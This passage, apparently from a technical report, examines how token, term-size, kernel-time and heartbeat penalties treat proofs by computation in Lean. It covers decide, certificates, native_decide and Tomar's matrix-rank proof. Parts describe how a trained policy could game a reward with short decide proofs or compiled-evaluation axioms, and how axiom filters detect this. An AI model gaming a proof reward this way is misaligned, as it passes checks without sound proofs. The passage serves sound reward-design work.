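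Rocq, formerly called Coq, is closer to Lean. Its tactics build a term, and the kernel checks the stored term when the user closes the proof with `Qed`. Term size and kernel time therefore apply to Rocq too, and a user can time the `Qed` step separately. Text length, tactic count and total running time can be used in all three systems, although a tactic in one may do far more than a tactic in another. Heartbeats are specific to Lean. Ullrich points out in *Scaling Lean to the next Millions of Lines of Proofs* that the other two systems can also postpone proof checking or run it in parallel, so their timings need care as well.

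### Who pays for kernel time

Let E be the cost of elaborating a proof and K the cost of checking its term. If people compile the source b times and re-check only the finished term r times, the total cost is

b · (E + K) + r · K.

During training, b is 1 and r is 0 for most proofs, because the developer compiles each sample once and discards it. Penalizing K alone would ignore E, which is usually the larger part. A time limit would stop the slowest searches, but it wouldn't penalize shorter failed searches.

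K matters more for proofs that people keep. At Stoll's average share of 4.7%, about 21 re-checks take as much compute as compiling the source once. For his number-field lemma, fewer than two re-checks take as much as running `convert` and the kernel once. Faster checkers raise these numbers. If nano-lean's 32-fold advantage on Mathlib applied to the average proof, nearly 700 re-checks would match one compilation.

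Lean's developers are also reducing how often people have to recompile. Lean's new module system keeps proofs private to their file, so changing a proof doesn't force other files to rebuild. This lowers b without changing r, so kernel time becomes a somewhat larger share of the computing time spent on a stored proof over its lifetime.

A training run that penalizes K should measure it inside Lean, as Nawrocki does, instead of exporting each sample to an outside checker. Each export includes everything the proof depends on, so the outside checker would re-check the same library lemmas for every sample. Even on tiny exports, the official kernel takes about 33 milliseconds in the Kernel Arena, which could hide the differences between short proofs. An outside checker is more useful for testing whether proofs are correct. A developer can export many accepted proofs together, so that the checker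 handles their shared lemmas only once, and then withdraw the reward from any proof it rejects.

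## Proofs by computation: a few tokens that cost the kernel hours

The small terms in section 7 that took the official kernel many seconds to check came from performance tests. Authors also write such terms on purpose. When a theorem covers finitely many cases, an author can have Lean run a program that checks them all. The proof may then be four tokens long, with a term that fits on one line. Neither surface length nor term size reflects the checking time, because the kernel spends nearly all of it running the program.

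### How `decide` works

The standard tactic for such proofs is `decide`. It needs a decision procedure for the goal, a function that returns either "true" with a proof or "false" with a disproof. Lean assembles the procedure from smaller ones. To decide "p and q", for example, it combines the procedures for p and for q. For a goal p, the tactic then works as follows:

1. Lean evaluates the procedure during elaboration. If the answer is "false", or the evaluation gets stuck, the tactic fails.
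2. If the answer is "true", the tactic writes the term `of_decide_eq_true (Eq.refl true)`.
3. The kernel checks that term.

Here `decide p` is the procedure's answer, and the lemma `of_decide_eq_true` derives p from the equation `decide p = true`. `Eq.refl true` is a proof that `true = true`, and the kernel accepts it as a proof of `decide p = true` only if `decide p` and `true` are equal by definition. To check this, the kernel unfolds the procedure and runs it until it returns `true`, but none of these steps appear in the term.

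By default, Lean runs a `decide` computation twice. According to The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof*, the variant `decide +kernel` skips the first evaluation, so only the kernel runs the computation. The kernel can also unfold definitions that the elaborator does not, so `decide +kernel` sometimes succeeds where plain `decide` gets stuck.

### The same two tokens at every bound

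Buzzard (2023), in *decide regression*, discusses the statement that a² + b² + c² ≠ 7 for all natural numbers a, b and c below 9. The proof is `by decide`. The procedure for deciding a statement about every k below n is recursive. If n is 0, there is nothing to check. Otherwise, the procedure decides the statement for every k below n − 1 and then tests n − 1. With three variables, Lean nests three of these procedures and tests 9 × 9 × 9 = 729 combinations.

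Raising the bound changes the statement but leaves the proof as it was:

| Bound on a, b and c | Combinations to test | Tokens in the proof |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 27 | 2 |
| 9 | 729 | 2 |
| 99 | 970,299 | 2 |
| 999 | 997,002,999 | 2 |

Lean would probably reach a limit on time or recursion depth well before the last row. Since 3² is more than 7, none of the three numbers can exceed 2, so checking 27 combinations is enough for any bound. A proof that establishes this first and then checks the 27 combinations needs a few dozen tokens. A token penalty favors `by decide` in every row, while a penalty on kernel time or heartbeats favors it only when the bound is small.

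The cost also depends on the implementation of the decision procedure. Buzzard's statement took a second or two in Lean 3 and timed out in Lean 4. Bhavik Mehta traced the slowdown to one step in the procedure, which used the tactic `cases` to examine the answer for the smaller bound. Using `match` there instead made the proof as fast as in Lean 3, with no change to the proof's text. Eric Rodriguez later wrote out the procedure more explicitly and saved another 6% of the heartbeats on a big example.

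### The three PhysLib problems

Three of the ten PhysLib problems in the Lean Refactor Arena have proofs that use `decide +kernel`. These problems belong to a particle physics classification of the sets of charges that particles can carry in a family of models. The charges must give the top quark its coupling and avoid certain dangerous effects. PhysLib lists the sets that meet both conditions and proves that the list is complete.

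Completeness follows from three finite checks. The first confirms that the list contains every acceptable way of filling out the smallest sets that allow the coupling. The other two confirm that adding one more charge, of either of two kinds, to a listed set never produces an acceptable set missing from the list. The Documentation Verification Report's *PhenoClosed* page lists the theorem that combines these facts and a decision procedure for the first.

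Rao and colleagues spent between $1.90 and $2.87 trying to improve each proof:

| Check | Tokens | Heartbeat units | Candidates tried | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List contains the completions | 4 → 4 | 64,051 → 64,051 | 301 | 33.33 |
| Adding a charge of the first kind | 12 → 6 | 74,041 → 74,071 | 254 | 49.99 |
| Adding a charge of the second kind | 12 → 6 | 79,108 → 94,924 | 241 | 43.34 |

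The four tokens in the first row are `by`, `decide`, `+` and `kernel`. Dropping `+` and `kernel` would be worth about 32,000 units at the Arena's exchange rate. But plain `decide` evaluates the procedure twice and may get stuck on the first evaluation, and none of the 301 candidates beat the original.

In the third row, the shorter proof uses 20% more heartbeats but scores higher. Saving six tokens offsets an increase of up to half the original's heartbeats, or 39,554, and the actual increase is 15,816. Under a penalty on heartbeats alone, the original would have scored higher. By Rao and colleagues' own scoring, these three problems lowered their mean over the whole benchmark from 90.40 to 87.99.

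The search had little room to reduce checking time because most of that time comes from definitions above the theorem, which entrants can't edit. In Buzzard's case, changing the decision procedure fixed the problem and also sped up other proofs that used it. A reward that scores the text of one proof gives a policy no credit for such a fix.

### Checking an answer instead of finding it

An author can reduce the kernel's work by doing the search outside the kernel. Weber (2024), in *Large-ish computation without Lean.ofReduceBool*, wanted to prove that any run of up to 16 consecutive integers contains one that shares no prime factor with any of the others. Two numbers in the run differ by at most 15, and any prime that divides both also divides their difference, so it is at most 13. The starting value's remainder after division by 2 × 3 × 5 × 7 × 11 × 13 = 30,030 therefore determines which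 numbers share a prime, so checking 30,030 starting values is enough.

Plain `decide` worked for runs of up to 7, which need only 30 starting values. It makes the kernel find the number that works in each run and compute greatest common divisors. Weber wrote a program to do this outside the kernel. For each pair of numbers x and y, the program records two integers s and t such that sx + ty = 1. Any common factor of x and y must divide 1, so the equation proves that they have none greater than 1, and the kernel only has to multiply and add to check it. This method worked for runs of up to 12, which need 2,310 starting values.

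The recorded integers are a certificate, and Lean stores them in the proof term. The source text stays short because a program generates the integers during compilation. Weber's method makes the term larger to save kernel time, so a penalty on term size would encourage a policy to go back to `decide`.

Writing programs for the kernel to run takes different skills from ordinary programming. In the same discussion, Joachim Breitner explained that arrays and fixed-width integers, which make ordinary programs fast, are slower in the kernel than lists and natural numbers. "It's really no fun to write code for kernel reduction," he wrote. Breitner had seen tenfold speedups in other calculations from rewriting functions in a form that the kernel unfolds more directly, but the same change saved Weber only 8%.

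Weber reached 16 only with `native_decide`, also written `decide +native`. This tactic compiles the decision procedure to machine code, runs it, and has the kernel accept the answer without proof, as an axiom. Mitra (2025), in *Proofs by computation*, asked for an intermediate tactic that runs compiled code and builds a proof of the result as it goes. Such a tactic could also produce very large terms, depending on how much it recorded.

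A badly arranged computation can still fail when compiled. Clune (2025), in *Native decide performance on bounded forall problems*, used `decide +native` to prove that shifting any number below 2¹⁵ right by 15 binary places gives 0. With 20 in place of 15, the same proof overflowed the stack, because the procedure for "every k below n" keeps a pending step for each value. An ordinary loop over the same million values finished quickly. Here too a general argument removes the need to check cases, since shifting right by 20 places divides by 2²⁰ and discards the remainder.

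### Ruling out 22 multiplications

The textbook method for multiplying two 3 × 3 matrices takes 27 multiplications. In 1976 Laderman found a method that takes 23. *The Rank of 3 × 3 Matrix Multiplication over F_2 Is 23* (Tomar, 2026) proved that 23 is the minimum, called the rank, over the two-element field, whose only numbers are 0 and 1, with 1 + 1 = 0. Rudich and Rousseau had already shown that at least 22 multiplications are necessary, so Tomar had to rule out exactly 22. AI tools helped find the proof and write both the programs and the Lean code.

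Each multiplication in such a method starts from one of the 2⁹ − 1 = 511 combinations of the first matrix's nine entries. Tomar proves restrictions on which 22 can occur together, such as that all 22 must be different. A program then lists the 75,327,600 sets of 22 that meet the restrictions, counting sets related by a symmetry as one. For each set, an exhaustive search shows that no choice of the remaining parts gives a correct method.

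The Lean proof doesn't rely on the search programs being correct. They produce certificates, and a checker written in Lean examines them. In outline, the proof rests on a theorem of this form:

```
theorem check_sound (d : Data) (h : check d = true) : Claim d
```

The theorem establishes that the checker is sound, meaning that whenever `check` returns true on some data, the corresponding claim holds. Lean verifies this theorem once, in the ordinary way. Each batch of data then needs only a proof that `check d = true`, which again means running a program. `decide` uses the same method, but here the author designs the checker and the certificates to make the computation fast.

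The certificates came to about 13 terabytes, so Tomar checked each one as the programs produced it and discarded nearly all of them. In the first version of the proof, Lean ran the largest checks as compiled code. The compiled checker took 1 to 2 milliseconds for each node of the main search, and Tomar estimates that compiled evaluation is 100 to 1,000 times as fast as the kernel. Even so, the computation took about 478,000 vCPU-hours, or roughly 55 years on a single virtual processor.

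For the second version, the kernel evaluated every check. One enumeration in the first version had 738 billion nodes, too many for the kernel, so Tomar replaced it with a new lemma and two enumerations totaling 74 billion nodes. The lemma, which has a short proof, shows that at most 11 of the 22 combinations can leave out the matrix's third row. The finished proof has 14.2 million Lean modules and took about 530,000 vCPU-hours to build, only 11% more than the first version.

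So the slower evaluator gave Tomar a reason to look for a better argument. A penalty on kernel time would give a policy the same reason, but a penalty on the tokens in each call to the checker would not. Repeating the full check still takes a lot of computation. Tomar deleted the certificates inside the modules, so anyone repeating it has to regenerate them and rebuild the modules.

### What compiled evaluation asks people to trust

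A proof that the kernel checks in full depends on the kernel and Lean's three standard axioms. Compiled evaluation adds to these dependencies. According to Lean's documentation for programmers, Lean compiles an expression, runs it, confirms that the result is true, and records that result as an axiom. The kernel accepts the axiom without repeating the computation. Tomar's first proof contains 4,381,047 of these axioms, nearly all from separate batches of certificates.

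Anyone who relies on that proof therefore has to trust Lean's compiler and runtime, the C compiler that builds the checkers, and an arithmetic library. Lean also lets authors give a function a faster implementation for compiled code, and each replacement has to agree with the original definition. If compiled code returns a different answer from the definition it implements, Lean can accept a false theorem.

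For this reason, Mathlib does not accept proofs that use `native_decide`. The independent checkers from section 7 can confirm that the soundness theorem holds and that the batches cover every case, but they can't confirm that the compiled checker returned true, because they have no access to the Lean compiler.

Tomar also reran a sample of 382 batches in Lean's interpreter, which avoids the C compiler but is 45 to 200 times slower than compiled code. All gave identical results. This suggests that the C compiler did not affect the results, but the sample is small and the interpreter still depends on Lean's own compiler.

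The Lean Language Reference describes compiled evaluation as generally trustworthy inside tactics such as `bv_decide`, which proves facts about fixed-width binary numbers, because the code involved is fixed and developers have vetted it. Direct use is riskier because the proof's author, in this case the policy being trained, can choose which code to run.

A reward can detect compiled evaluation by listing the axioms behind each proof. Through Lean 4.28, every use appeared as one axiom, `Lean.trustCompiler`. Since 4.29, `decide +native` and `bv_decide` create a separate axiom for each computation, so a filter that searches for the old name would miss them. A filter that accepts only the three standard axioms works before and after the change.

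### Computation as the intended proof

Proving a checker sound and then running it is an established method. Tomar cites the Coq (now Rocq) proof of the four color theorem, which states that four colors are enough to give neighboring countries different colors on any map. Appel and Haken first proved the theorem in 1976 by reducing it to a long list of configurations that a computer could check. This troubled some mathematicians because nobody could check the computer's work by hand.

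Georges Gonthier, who described his Coq proof of the four color theorem in 2008, made the computation part of the proof. He wrote the checking program in Coq's own language and proved it correct, and Coq then ran it. The proof needed no extra axioms because Coq's kernel includes a compiled evaluator, but anyone who relies on the proof must trust that evaluator. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack equal spheres, compiled and ran a verified program to list the graphs that could give a counterexample.

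Sometimes computation is the right proof. Dorais (2025), in *About `Nat.all`/`Nat.any`*, wanted to verify relationships between properties of Unicode characters. The Unicode standard consists largely of tables, so no general principle explains why a property holds, and the only proof is to check all 1,114,112 code points. The kernel handled a range of 17 but hit its recursion limit on the full range. Dorais planned to assume the results as an axiom and run the checks separately at regular intervals.

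Ebner (2026), in *SafeJIT*, used `decide +kernel` for a similar purpose. SafeJIT is a small JavaScript engine with a Lean proof that its executable never crashes. The proof works with a list of machine instructions that a script extracted from the executable. In the RISC-V version, `decide +kernel` confirms that this list matches the raw bytes of the file. The check takes about 80 seconds, and it means nobody has to trust the script. A more insightful proof would probably add little here, since the claim is only that two long lists agree. Ebner avoided `native_decide`, but counts the compiled part of `bv_decide` among the things a reader has to trust.

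The case for computation is weaker when nobody has looked hard for an alternative. Weber knew of a published case analysis by S. S. Pillai that would avoid checking thousands of runs. When the kernel couldn't handle an enumeration, Tomar found a lemma that removed most of it. The failure of 301 candidates suggests that the four-token PhysLib proof is hard to beat, but they all came from one small-budget search that couldn't change the definitions. A computation also shows that a statement is true without explaining why, so a library's maintainers may prefer a longer proof even when the computation is fast.

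### How each penalty treats these proofs

A finite claim like Weber's can have several kinds of proof, and each measure ranks them differently:

| Proof | Surface length | Term size | Kernel time |
|---|---|---|---|
| `by decide +kernel` | 4 tokens | tiny | the whole computation |
| Checker with a certificate | short if a program writes the certificate | large | checking only |
| `by native_decide` | 2 tokens | tiny, plus an axiom | almost none |
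| General argument | usually longer | usually moderate | usually small |

A penalty on token count or tactic count rewards a policy for trying `decide` on every finite problem, however much work the kernel has to do. If the reward allows compiled evaluation, a token penalty favors it even more, because `by native_decide` is two tokens shorter than `by decide +kernel`.

Penalizing term size doesn't correct this, since the term contains little more than "true". The penalty also discourages certificates, because a policy could shrink its term by deleting the certificate and having the kernel search for the answer again. Weber and Tomar did the opposite to make their proofs feasible.

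Of the three penalties, only kernel time measures the computation directly. It favors certificates over blind search, and a general argument over both, provided the policy can find one. It barely penalizes compiled evaluation, so a developer who uses it also has to reject proofs that rely on the extra axioms compiled evaluation adds. Because it ignores elaboration, it penalizes `decide` and `decide +kernel` equally, even though `decide` normally evaluates the procedure twice.

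Heartbeats count both evaluations as long as parallel elaboration is off, and the PhysLib proofs show that kernel reduction can clearly raise the count. Heartbeats can also miss much of the work that compiled code does, in addition to the arithmetic on very large numbers mentioned in section 7. Because of the compiled code, a heartbeat penalty needs the same check on axioms.

These penalties need not stop a policy from using computation where nothing else works, because the reward from section 1 caps the penalty. But the cap also removes the incentive to speed up a very slow proof. With a cap of 50,000 heartbeat units, the two versions of the third PhysLib proof, at 79,108 and 94,924 units, would earn the same reward.
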